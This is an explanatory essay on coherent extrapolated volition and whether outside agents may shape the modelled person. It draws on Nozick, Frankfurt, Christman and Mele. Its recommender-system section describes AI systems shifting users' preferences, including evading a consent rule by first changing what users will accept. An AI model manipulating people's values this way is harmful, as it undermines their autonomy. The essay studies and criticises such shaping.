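# Coherent extrapolated volition: may an outside agent shape the person being extrapolated?

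## How a person's volition is extrapolated

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) should aim to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, published it in 2004 through the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The AI would work out what people would want if they were better informed, had thought for longer and had matured further, and it would act where those wants agree. It would do this instead of simply carrying out people's requests or following a list of moral rules written by its programmers. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, counts CEV among the early versions of indirect normativity, an approach in which designers specify how to find the goal rather than the goal itself.

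### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is box B, because he would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was. A person's volition is what she would want under specified better conditions, rather than what she asks for now.

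A helper who knows the diamond is in box B could advise Fred to ask for that box, hand it to him, open both boxes and let him look, set fire to box A, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time. Most of these get Fred his diamond, but they differ in what he learns and how much they leave to him. If she opens the boxes, he sees where the diamond is and still makes the choice himself, whereas if she secretly moves it, he gets what he wanted without learning that it had been in box B.

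The box case is easy because knowing the fact barely changes Fred. Yudkowsky then asks him a much harder question about what the code of a benevolent superintelligence should look like. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. To answer, he would need years of schooling, new skills, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps more intelligence. Yudkowsky says that different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs, and that today's Fred might not recognise himself in any of them. Yet some of Fred's present wishes are already relevant. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

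Yudkowsky calls the procedure that extrapolates a person's volition a "dynamic". It takes knowledge about the person, Fred, possibly a complete readout of his brain, and whatever else the AI knows about the world, and estimates what Fred would want. Suppose someone could insert new knowledge into Fred's mind, have him sit and think for a year, let him grow up for another fifty, and then see what his opinion was. The AI tries to approximate this ideal by predicting the result. A procedure could have the same name without doing this, for example if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and read messages in the movement of its leaves.

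### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky states the definition as a string of conditions, in terms he himself calls poetic, and then explains each condition with a small case.

The example of the boxes illustrates "knew more". If Fred knew the diamond was in box B, he would ask for that box. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition on the point is muddled if Fred refuses even to consider that he may be wrong, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is, and would still be indignant on finding box A empty.

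"Thought faster" covers cases where more time to think would change what a person wants to do. For example, a person plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but with another week to think, she would see and prefer a neater plan that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the clause to include thinking better as well as longer, for instance by running her existing mental processes on more neurons.

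The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" concerns character. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says that he must because Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and has made up the justification, but also that he believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI projects Fred's growth and finds that this hope would deepen over the years, even after he gave up the mythology that accompanied it. It then projects the effect of reducing his hatred and finds that he would be horrified at his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. Importantly, the AI reduces the hatred in its projection because Fred already wishes to be without it.

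The phrase "had grown up farther together" adds other people to the extrapolation. Yudkowsky thinks a person who made every decision alone in a padded cell is the wrong person to extrapolate. The projection should include the social life she would predictably have, partly for accuracy and partly because company helps make people nicer. It need not follow every social influence to its end. For example, Yudkowsky suggests that the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show might not be worth following.

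Under the condition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", the AI determines whether a person would want a given desire included before it extrapolates her volition. A smoker, for instance, might prefer that the AI leave out her craving for cigarettes when it works out what she would want on reflection.

In every clause, the starting direction has to come from the person as she is now. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an invented word, "flongy". It is no use asking what definition of "flongy" she would choose if she were flongier, because the question is circular. But she can ask what definition of wisdom she would choose if she knew more and thought faster, and then what definition that wiser self would choose, with each round starting from the result of the last. He compares the extrapolation to climbing a mountain from the foothills of the present self, without being lifted by a hook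 from the summit.

### Spread, muddle and distance

An extrapolation can go wrong or run out in several ways, and Yudkowsky offers measures for them, which he describes as makeshift.

Spread is how far the possible results differ from one another. A person's extrapolated volition on bananas has spread if, instead of predictably wanting one tomorrow, she has a 30 per cent chance of wanting one, depending on things that nobody can know or compute in advance. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would not want the banana if she got it but would complain if she did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated want to the living person. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it looked obvious in retrospect, as with Fred's change of heart about Steve. At a long distance,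 she would find the result incomprehensible.

These quantities interact with the clauses. If Fred has not decided what kind of person he wants to be, that uncertainty can affect a vast number of later choices and widen the spread. The wish to be better can also narrow the spread. Someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were a nicer person.

When spread is high, the AI should leave the matter open. If the future course of humankind depends on decisions people have not yet made, it should keep the options available and wait for them to decide. Yudkowsky insists that a young AI must not guess when spread and muddle grow too large. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. Leaving the matter open treats a wide range of possible results as information about the person. A procedure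 that always returned a single answer would hide how easily she might have ended up wanting something else.

### From one person to humankind

So far the procedure yields a separate result for each person. The word "coherent" refers to how the AI uses these results. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces a clarification by Yudkowsky that the word means the AI should act on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition, not that the volition must be coherent.

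In the 2004 account, coherence is strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions, with little muddle or spread on the point at issue and no strong opposition. It differs from a majority vote because intensity counts. A faint and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than steering people towards something specific. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That may be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Humanity may turn out to want nothing in this sense, in which case the AI must not manufacture agreement.

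Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky takes some of this back. He had confused a description of a pleasant world to live in with a description of the first procedure to run, and he moves the rules about agreement mostly into the description of the world. He presents CEV as an initial dynamic, meaning the first extrapolation procedure, which the programmers write and which may later replace itself. Once it works well enough to answer hard questions, the AI can use it to work out what procedure people would want in its place, or whether they would want one at all. The clause "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" refers to this ability to replace itself. The programmers therefore need to write only a satisfactory procedure, and the best one can be found later. Yudkowsky gives the same reason for leaving a bill of rights out of the first version. He concedes that the programmers' choice of starting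 point may still have a huge effect on the outcome.

### The later restatement and the standing of the idea

*Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later article by Yudkowsky on the reference website Arbital, deals with a single person and reduces the directions of extrapolation to three: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. It gives an example of each. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, one brings her lemonade because she would want it if she knew. A man who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. A campaigner against green shoes who believes she is good-hearted might stop if she saw a printout of her emotions that showed her bitterness.

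Arbital's version differs from the 2004 one in two ways that bear on outside influence. It omits growing up together with other people from the list of directions, and it adds that the arguments must not be "hacking my brain". A rotating spiral pattern, for example, might change a person's mind by overpowering it, so Arbital uses conditions that the person herself would endorse to separate valid arguments from those that merely change minds. The article also names ideal advisor theories among the idea's closest relatives in academic philosophy. Roughly, these theories hold that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of her would want for her.

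Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents CEV as the ideal thing to do with an AI whose makers are extremely confident they can align it on complicated targets. Yudkowsky does not propose it for the first superintelligence anyone builds, and the Arbital article suggests that a project might adopt it for a second AI, after a first that performs limited tasks. On that account, even phrases such as "know more" look value-laden, and the AI would probably have to learn what people mean by them before it could start. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, last updated in 2025, Yudkowsky says more bluntly that CEV is far out of reach for a first try. *Position* (2026) objects to the target itself and prefers a fixed floor of honesty, accuracy, competence and lawfulness. It argues that CEV still defines correctness as what humanity would want, so nothing can count as correct until someone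 has solved the whole extrapolation problem.

People now often use "CEV" more loosely, to mean the extrapolation of one individual. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), the LessWrong writer habryka imagines a ruler who is under no pressure to hold on to power, can choose to make himself smarter and wiser, and can learn any fact he likes. This ruler directs his own improvement, whereas in Yudkowsky's 2004 picture somebody else performs the upgrades. The two versions give the person very different control over what happens to her.

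### The living person and the modelled person

Extrapolating a person's volition involves two figures who are easy to confuse. The living person is the actual Fred, who carries on with his day while the AI works. The modelled person is the representation of Fred as he would develop, where development means the whole sequence of changes in his beliefs, values and character. For example, the modelled Fred might learn where the diamond is, think for a year, and lose his hatred of Steve.

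The AI's model of a person may not be very detailed. Yudkowsky expects the AI to predict general features of the outcome with reasonable confidence, and thinks this might suffice without a perfect copy of anyone. He worries that a simulation could become so detailed that it is itself a person, and he admits that ruling out such simulations could limit accuracy or bias the result. However coarse the model is, what the modelled Fred comes to want helps decide what the AI does to the living Fred's world.

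The living Fred can leave a teacher he distrusts, but the modelled Fred encounters whatever the procedure supplies or predicts, in whatever order it comes. If the different people he could become would write different AIs, then anyone who can choose what he encounters may also be able to choose, within limits, what he ends up wanting. This could include the other people in the model, the extrapolating system, its programmers, and perhaps an AI that someone builds inside the modelled future. Which of them, if any, should be allowed to influence the modelled person as he changes?

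## What the ban would forbid

The strictest answer is that an extrapolation counts as Fred's volition only if no outside agent constrained or shaped the modelled Fred along the way. Whether this rule is sensible depends heavily on what "constrain" and "shape" cover. A loose reading would rule out even a birthday present from an aunt, while a narrow one could permit a skilled censor. The literature on CEV seems to contain no canonical statement of such a ban, so the four versions below, including their names and notation, are reconstructions rather than published positions.

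### Outside agents, constraining and shaping

An outside agent is anyone, other than the person being extrapolated, who can act on her development, whether from inside the model or by building or running it. A flood is not an outside agent, even if it changes her more than any teacher does, because it has no goals and makes no choices. Her earlier self isn't one either, because if she resolves at twenty to become patient and is patient at forty, she made that change herself.

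An outside agent constrains the person being extrapolated if it blocks a change she would otherwise have made, for example by withholding an option or a piece of information. The baseline is what she would have done without the interference, so a librarian who chooses not to stock a book she would never have opened has not constrained her.

An agent shapes the person being extrapolated when it chooses what she encounters because of the values the encounter will produce in her. Whether a choice counts as shaping therefore depends on the agent's reason for making it. Suppose two uncles each give a girl the same book about whales, one because it was cheap and the other because he hopes she will become a conservationist. The book may affect her the same way in both cases, but only the second uncle is shaping her.

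An agent can constrain people without shaping them, or the reverse, though censors usually do both. A school that closes its music room to save money constrains a child who would have become a musician, whatever it thinks of her values. A propagandist who adds leaflets to an open library shapes its readers without blocking anything.

Informing and coercing people are mostly not shaping, and neither is affecting them unintentionally. Telling Fred that the diamond is in box B informs him by correcting a belief, without changing his wish for the diamond. Informing becomes shaping when the speaker chooses which truths to tell by how they will affect the listener's values. Coercion changes what people do. A robber gets the wallet without making his victim want to give it up, but a state that makes schoolchildren recite an oath every morning may well expect them to adopt its values, and then it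 is shaping them too. An example of unintentional influence is Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, which Yudkowsky recalls reading when he began thinking about models of volition. Egan presumably did not write it to change what Yudkowsky worked on.

Persuasion is harder to classify. Someone who argues with Fred that hatred is never a reason to kill chooses her arguments in the hope of changing what he values, so by the definition above she shapes him. A fair test of honest persuasion seems to be whether she would drop an argument on discovering that it was unsound, however well it worked on him. But exempting her on that basis requires a standard of soundness for moral arguments, which is a large part of what the extrapolation is supposed to find. It is simpler to count persuasion about values as shaping and then see which versions of the ban would permit it.

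Philosophers who write about manipulation draw the lines differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons, will not use force, and may turn to charm, exaggeration or guilt. Noggle (2021) writes in *Manipulation in politics* that distinguishing manipulation from persuasion, coercion and physical force is both important and difficult. Shaping cuts across these categories, because Irving may charm Tonya into a single act without changing her values, while an honest sermon may aim to remake them.

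The nearest published distinction comes from work on recommender systems, the software that picks what a platform's users see next. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) distinguishes self-development, in which a person changes her own preferences by gathering knowledge or experience, from manipulation, in which an external party changes them deliberately and without her permission. Manipulation can happen even if she knows about it and understands how it works. Shaping is broader than manipulation in this sense because it can happen with or without her permission.

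### Why a side-constraint differs from a goal

The ban is a side-constraint, the philosopher Robert Nozick's term in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for a limit on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. Because a side-constraint is not itself one of the goals, no amount of progress on them can justify breaking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates this with a case in which A can stop W from killing X, Y and Z only by killing B. If the aim were to minimize killings, A should kill B. On Nozick's view A must not, because B's right limits what A may do to him, even when violating it would mean fewer violations of the same right overall.

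The difference between a goal and a side-constraint applies to shaping as well as killing. Suppose the extrapolating system foresees that a preacher in the model will remake the values of a thousand modelled people, and that it could prevent this by slightly changing the values of one of his early followers. A system that aimed to minimise shaping would change the follower's values. A system under a side-constraint against shaping would have to find another way to deal with the preacher, or treat the thousand results as unreliable. It also could not shape anyone to make the final result kinder or less spread out.

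Yudkowsky already imposes one rule of this form. He says the programmers have an unalterable duty not to tinker with a running CEV, although they may shut it down: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He is much less strict about shaping by anyone else. He grants that a selfish 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity might vote to ensure that the other 20 per cent also grew up selfish, which is a clear case of shaping. He declines to write a rule against this into the initial dynamic, because the rule would add complexity and might exclude something that made more sense than he had thought.

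People can waive Nozick's constraints, and this feature carries over to the ban more easily than some others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone has a right not to be struck on the nose, and a boxer waives it by agreeing to a match. The authorisation version of the ban rests on the same idea.

A ban on paternalism is harder to justify. Nozick's main argument is that people lead separate lives, so nobody may impose a loss on one person to benefit others. According to the encyclopedia, this argument does not by itself rule out interference that leaves the person better off. Yet a well-meaning designer would be most tempted by this kind of shaping, such as moving the modelled Fred away from hatred for Fred's own good. A ban on it has to protect Fred's choices even when they leave him worse off, and Nozick's support for that protection is, according to the encyclopedia,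 suggestive but not compelling.

Compensation does not solve the problem either. Nozick allows some violations of people's boundaries if the victim is compensated enough to end up no worse off. But an agent who can choose a person's later values can choose ones that make her content with what happened to her, and she will then report no loss. Nozick also leaves open whether rights might give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". A ban inside CEV could include such an exception, but someone would have to decide what counts as a catastrophe.

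### Four versions of the ban

Let sₜ stand for the modelled person's state at stage t, meaning her beliefs, values and character. Let iₜ be the information and time to think that she receives at that stage, and let aₜ be what the outside agent does. Her next state is then

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, iₜ, aₜ)

where F describes how she in fact changes. The process starts from the living person's state, s₀, and runs until a final state, sₙ, from which the system reads off her volition, V. Separating iₜ from aₜ is a simplification, because somebody decides what information arrives and in what order, and that somebody may be the extrapolating system. Each version of the ban is a condition on aₜ.

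Under **isolation**, no outside agent acts on the person, so aₜ = 0 at every stage. She still learns and thinks, so her next state is F(sₜ, iₜ, 0). This comes close to the padded cell that Yudkowsky rejects.

**No-steering** lets the agent do anything to her except what it chooses for its effect on her values in some later state. One way to check is whether the agent would still have done aₜ if it had believed aₜ would not change her values. The uncle who bought the cheap book passes this test, but the hopeful uncle does not.

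**Authorisation.** If aₜ fails the no-steering condition, the person in state sₜ must have agreed to aₜ. Agreement from the person in state sₜ₊₁ does not count, because aₜ helped to produce her. Yudkowsky, who describes himself as a former "protected memory" libertarian, used to hold a similar but stricter view about real people, which ruled out even the smallest effect on someone without her consent. He is no longer sure, because he thinks removing all such effects would destroy much of human nature, including some of the good in it.

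**Independence.** If g is the agent's goals and V(g) is the person's volition when the agent acts on those goals, independence requires that V(g) = V(g′) for any two sets of goals the agent might have had. This applies only to the end of the process, so the agent may do a great deal to her along the way, provided she would have ended up wanting the same things whatever the agent's goals. A designer would have to specify which goals to consider, because hardly anything could satisfy the condition if those goals included a wish to destroy her brain.

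Isolation is the most demanding version of the ban, because an agent that does nothing cannot steer, needs no permission and cannot make the result depend on its goals. Authorisation permits everything that no-steering permits, as well as authorised steering. Independence and no-steering can each hold without the other. A father who loves boats may take his daughter sailing every weekend without trying to shape her character, and she may still grow into someone quite different from the daughter a chess player would have raised. He satisfies no-steering but fails independence. A tutor who works to make a pupil honest, when she would have become honest anyway, satisfies independence but fails no-steering.

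The independence condition covers a case that Yudkowsky's measure of spread misses. Suppose that the modelled Fred, left alone, has an even chance of coming to value solitude over company, and that a solitary mentor would raise the chance to 90 per cent while a sociable one would lower it to 10. If the model contains only the solitary mentor, Fred's volition has less spread than it would with no mentor. The AI is supposed to leave a matter open when spread is high, but here the mentor's influence has made an open question look nearly settled. The AI can detect this dependence on the mentor only if it also works out what Fred would have wanted had the mentor's tastes been different.

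Engineers have tried similar conditions on recommender systems. Ashton and Franklin describe a 2021 proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues in which the system serves the preferences a user would have had if she had never dealt with it, so that it has no incentive to change her actual ones. In a 2022 proposal by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, the algorithm may not use a change in the user's preferences as a means to its objective. Both proposals resemble no-steering. Micah Carroll and colleagues, also in 2022, penalise a system for shifting users' preferences in ways that a random selection of items would not have, which is closer to independence because a random selection doesn't reflect anyone's goals.

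Ashton and Franklin find all of these unsatisfactory. Some users welcome a shift that the recommender causes, and they argue that causal analysis alone cannot distinguish welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. They would have the system ask users first, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. This is the authorisation version applied to software, and they concede that a system could evade this requirement by first changing what the user is willing to accept.

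### The same five cases under each version

The verdicts depend on details, so it helps to fix some.

- A teacher sets the books that explain her subject best and gives no thought to her pupils' values. With another teacher's list, they would have grown up to want somewhat different things.
- A mother forbids her nine-year-old son to smoke, because she does not want him to become someone who craves cigarettes. He objects. Without the rule he would have smoked for some years, given it up, and ended with the same values.
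- A propagandist tells a woman nothing but true stories, all of them about crimes by people from the next valley, in order to make her hate them. She never agreed to this, and a propagandist with the opposite aim would have left her fond of them.
- A prison warden removes political memoirs from the library because they start fights. He does not care what the prisoners believe. One of them would have read the memoirs and become a lifelong campaigner.
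- A timid woman asks an older colleague to help her become braver, and he sets about it. If he had had other ideals, she would have come away with other values.

| Case | Isolation | No-steering | Authorisation | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher who sets a syllabus | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Forbids |
| Parent who forbids a harmful habit | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| Propagandist who uses only true statements | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
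| Warden who removes certain books | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Forbids |
| Mentor the person chose | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |

Only the propagandist's case comes out the same under every version of the ban. All of them forbid what he does, which seems right. A rule against lying would not have stopped him, since each of his stories is true. Under the independence version, though, the verdict depends on how much the woman goes on to learn. If the extrapolation later gave her the full record of the valley, including the kindnesses, his selection of stories might not affect the result, and the independence version would then not forbid it.

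The warden is the worst case for the no-steering and authorisation versions. The prisoner's extrapolation loses a lifelong commitment because of some fights over library books. Neither version forbids this, because both cover only shaping, and the warden merely constrains. One could add a clause against blocking any change the person would otherwise have made. That would rule out what the warden did, but it would also rule out every school timetable that put chemistry at the same hour as art.

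Every version except independence forbids the mother's rule, and most people would think it wrong to forbid it. A nine-year-old cannot authorise his own upbringing, and waiting until he could would mean not bringing him up. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life a helper should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond what the friend would readily agree to, but he mentions parents and children as an exception that society recognises, and a dangerous one. The independence version allows the mother's rule only because the boy would have given up smoking anyway. If he would otherwise have formed a lifelong habit that changed what he valued, the independence version would have forbidden the rule, even though it would have helped him most in that case.

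Only authorisation allows the mentor's help, which is the natural answer. No-steering forbids the help, even though the woman asked for it, because it is meant to change her. Independence forbids it because the mentor's own ideals affect the outcome. Independence could allow a more disciplined mentor, one who worked towards the courage she described and would have done the same whatever he admired himself, but such mentors are rare.

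The example of the teacher shows how much the independence version excludes. Almost any schooling leaves some mark of the person who planned it, so a strict reading rules out education, as isolation does. The no-steering version gives a more comfortable answer because it permits her choice of books, but that answer depends on her motive. If she had chosen the same books to make her pupils patriotic, it would forbid the choice. Many teachers of literature or history would admit to some hope of that kind.

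### A spoiled result and a wrong done

In these cases, calling a verdict wrong can mean either that it is unreliable evidence of what the person wants or that the shaper wronged the person. Shaping makes the result less reliable to the extent that the result follows the shaper's wishes and would have been different if someone with other wishes had done the shaping. The shaper may also have wronged the person, whether or not anyone ever uses the result. A pollster who asks a leading question, for example, makes the answer less reliable but hardly wrongs anybody.

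The mother is probably right to forbid smoking, but if her rule had permanently changed her son's values, his lifelong distaste for cigarettes would be weak evidence of what he would have wanted without it. The mentor does not wrong the timid woman, since she asked for his help. But she may have asked for courage and also picked up his contempt for caution, and in that case an AI would be mistaken to treat her new values as entirely her own. Conversely, a cult recruiter who works for years on someone who would have reached the same beliefs by herself may wrong her badly without changing V.

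Whether shaping could wrong the modelled Fred depends on how detailed the model is. If it is only a coarse prediction, there is nobody inside it to wrong. If it is detailed enough to be a person, a possibility that worried Yudkowsky, shaping could wrong that person directly. In either case, the system could wrong the living Fred by rearranging his world to satisfy wants that someone else had planted in the model.

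These two concerns lead to different kinds of rule. Spoiling comes in degrees, and it can be reasonable to accept a little for a large gain in knowledge, as scientists accept a slightly biased instrument when the alternative is very noisy. A designer who cared only about evidence would therefore want to measure how far the result depends on the agent's goals, as in the independence version, and would have little reason to make the limit absolute. A side-constraint in Nozick's sense rests more naturally on the idea of wronging someone. So does the importance of permission, because permission can turn a wrong into a service. Permission does much less to protect the evidence. If a woman freely agrees to let a hypnotist choose her politics, he may do her no wrong, but her new opinions will mostly reflect what he wanted.

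## Does shaping by another make the result no longer the person's own?

The woman who lets a hypnotist choose her politics will hold her new opinions sincerely and may defend them well. It would still be odd for a superintelligence to rearrange the world to suit those opinions on the ground that they are hers. The main argument for the ban starts from this oddity. Nobody seems to have published it in quite this form, though philosophers have disputed its parts for decades:

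1. An extrapolated want has a claim on us only because it is what this person would want.
2. Values that another agent installed in her express that agent's aims, not hers.
3. Without a limit on outside agents, an extrapolation can install values.
4. So an extrapolation needs a limit on outside agents.

### Why an extrapolated want has a claim at all

Suppose the modelled Fred, after another fifty years of growing up, wants people to leave the forests of his islands alone. The AI might act on this wish because a Fred who has learned and thought so much is probably right about forests. An equally wise stranger's wish would then do as well, and a shaper who made Fred wiser would have done no damage. The AI might instead act on the wish because it is what Fred himself would ask for if he could see further. The argument for the ban works only if the wish counts because it is Fred's.

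Yudkowsky mostly thinks that shaping by another makes the result no longer the person's own. He considers it an advantage of CEV that humanity never hands its destiny to an external god, even a humane one. He also denies that the output has any moral authority, so a person who disagrees with it has no obligation to change her mind, which would be a strange thing to say if the output were simply advice from people who knew better. And he strongly dislikes the suggestion that the AI give more weight to the volitions of wise and kind people, because it seems to him like taking the vote away from everyone else.

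He does make exceptions if a first attempt at CEV fails. He would then consider extrapolating an idealised generic human, perhaps with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. The resulting volition would not be any living person's own. Someone who would be just as happy with one of these substitutes has no reason to worry about whether a volition is really Fred's.

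Each person's ownership of the result also weakens once the AI combines people's volitions. Yudkowsky thinks it might treat humankind as a statistical aggregate and pick measures that are acceptable across the range of likely results, which may not match any individual's best decision. He would enjoy knowing that his own choices had played a part, but he guesses that CEV can work without that. Among billions of people, a propagandist who installs a few values in one victim probably makes little difference. But CEV takes account of how many people want something and how strongly, so an agent who installs his aim in a million modelled people in effect votes a million times. Yudkowsky says that the programmers do not deserve a bigger vote than anyone else, and it is hard to see why a broadcaster or a preacher would. Fairness between people therefore gives the ban some support even where one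 person's ownership of the result hardly matters.

### Frankfurt and the present structure of desire

An installed value could express the installer's aims and still be the person's own. A daughter may love the sea because her father set out to make her love it, and the love may be no less hers. To tell whether an installed value can be a person's own, we need an account of what makes any value someone's own. Philosophers have mostly looked for one in theories of autonomy, or self-government.

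In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some other desire. A person has a second-order volition when she wants a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt thinks that having such volitions is essential to being a person.

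Frankfurt compares three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates it, fights it and loses. He wants his desire to abstain to win, so it makes sense for him to say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires should win. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would take steps to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt says this man takes the drug of his own free will because he wants the craving to move him, even though it would have done so anyway.

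On this view, it makes no difference how the desires got there. In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that somebody deliberately made the willing addict addicted. He accepts that both people may then be fully responsible for the drug-taking, though neither is solely responsible. He compares them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. Each is fully responsible for the light going on.

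If ownership works in the same way, a value can be entirely Fred's even if someone else planned for him to have it. Suppose a mentor gives the modelled Fred both a love of solitude and the wish to be moved by it. Fred's desires then have the structure Frankfurt requires, so the resulting volition is his, and we can't forbid the mentor's shaping on the ground that it isn't. Fred would be in the position of the unwilling addict only if the mentor gave him the love without the wish.

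Critics have mostly attacked the special authority of higher-order desires. In *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive*, Taylor (2015) explains that a second-order volition is itself a desire, so it is unclear why it needs no endorsement from a third-order one, and so on without end. Frankfurt replies that a person can commit herself decisively. If she wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on her work, she has settled the matter for every higher level. But a skilled shaper could instill that decisiveness too. In *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, Hyun (1999) argues that appealing to higher-order desires cannot guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination may have produced those desires as well.

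Wieland's *The Abnegated Self* describes someone who wants whatever another person, B, wants, and who treats a reason as her own if and only if it is B's. Her desires may fit her reasons, her life may make a continuous story, and she may endorse her desires at a higher level. She can also appear to have the recognition from other people that Wieland lists as a further feature of a strong self. Yet an AI that extrapolated her would mostly learn more about B, and if it extrapolated B as well, it would count B's wishes twice.

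Frankfurt's view also has the opposite problem of making people's faults look foreign to them. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Michael Smith, in *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), want to allow that people can accurately see that they are not as they would like to be, without treating their shortcomings as alien. That seems true of Fred's hatred of Steve. The hatred is Fred's own, and he would be fooling himself to say otherwise. Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition because Fred hopes to lose it, wherever it came from. So a desire can be a person's own and still not belong in her volition, and the AI has to determine separately where a value came from and whether she wants to keep it.

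### Dworkin and Christman on how desires arise

The obvious fix is to consider the person's history as well, as Gerald Dworkin did in his 1981 essay *The Concept of Autonomy*. He kept a condition much like Frankfurt's, that the person must identify with her desires, and added a second, which he called procedural independence. It requires that the identification not come from influences that make it alien to her, such as hypnotic suggestion or coercive persuasion. A theory of procedural independence would distinguish influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them.

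This is very close to what a defender of the ban wants, but it doesn't quite say which influences subvert a person's reflection. A sermon, an economics degree and a year in a monastery all change how people reflect, and each has critics who say it subverts reflection. Dworkin later dropped the requirement of identification and treated autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept them or try to change them. He did not limit what an autonomous person may want. She can even choose to live under someone else's orders, so the AI cannot conclude from a wish to obey that someone planted it.

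John Christman offers a more definite test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). He starts from the observation that nobody is self-made and looks for a way to tell which histories leave people with values of their own. Mele (1993) quotes Christman's three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended; if her lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection; and if her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) regards this attention to how people acquire their beliefs and desires as a crucial advance on Frankfurt and Dworkin.

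The woman whose propagandist told her only true stories about crimes in the next valley would probably fail Christman's test, because she would have resisted if she had watched him leave out every kindness. If so, her hatred is not autonomous, even though each story was true and she may endorse the hatred wholeheartedly. The conditions apply to one desire at a time, which is useful in mixed cases. The timid woman's new courage may pass, while her mentor's contempt for caution may fail if she picked it up without noticing.

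An AI could apply this test more easily than a human judge. It could pause the modelled woman, make a separate branch in which she learns how her hatred is forming, see whether she resists, and then discard the branch. This would take little computation compared with extrapolating her whole life without the propagandist.

The result depends heavily on the person, though. A greedy boy might resist his parents' efforts to make him generous if he saw what they were doing. Christman's rationality condition doesn't help much, because it mainly requires people to avoid obvious inconsistency, and a boy can be consistently greedy. Other people would welcome almost any influence. Christman accepts that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way, and he would not call her non-autonomous for it. He would presumably say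 the same of the hypnotist's client, provided that the decision to see the hypnotist was her own.

Christman also rejects the simpler view that a person's values are her own if they fit together well enough. He points out that brainwashing may leave someone with a perfectly coherent set of desires, and that she may go on developing her life along the same lines, so that her whole life is "coherently" manipulated. The modelled Fred could be in this position after fifty years, and nothing in his final state would reveal it.

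### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's best-known case, from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, directly challenges the view that only the present structure of desire matters. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, every day, and loves it. Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful reflection she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants more work out of Beth. When persuasion fails, he secretly has psychologists find out what drives Ann, then has a team of brainwashers give Beth the same values and remove those that compete with them. Beth now loves working twelve hours a day and approves of doing so on reflection.

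Ann and Beth are now psychological twins in the relevant respects, so any account based only on their present desires implies that both are autonomous or that neither is. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and that Beth, at least on waking, is not. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, quote a harsher pair of cases from Mele's later work. Chuck has deliberately trained himself to be wholehearted about cruelty, and he kills a man. Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth, wakes with Chuck's values, which psychologists implanted while she slept, and she kills a neighbour. Many people will hold Chuck responsible but not Sally.

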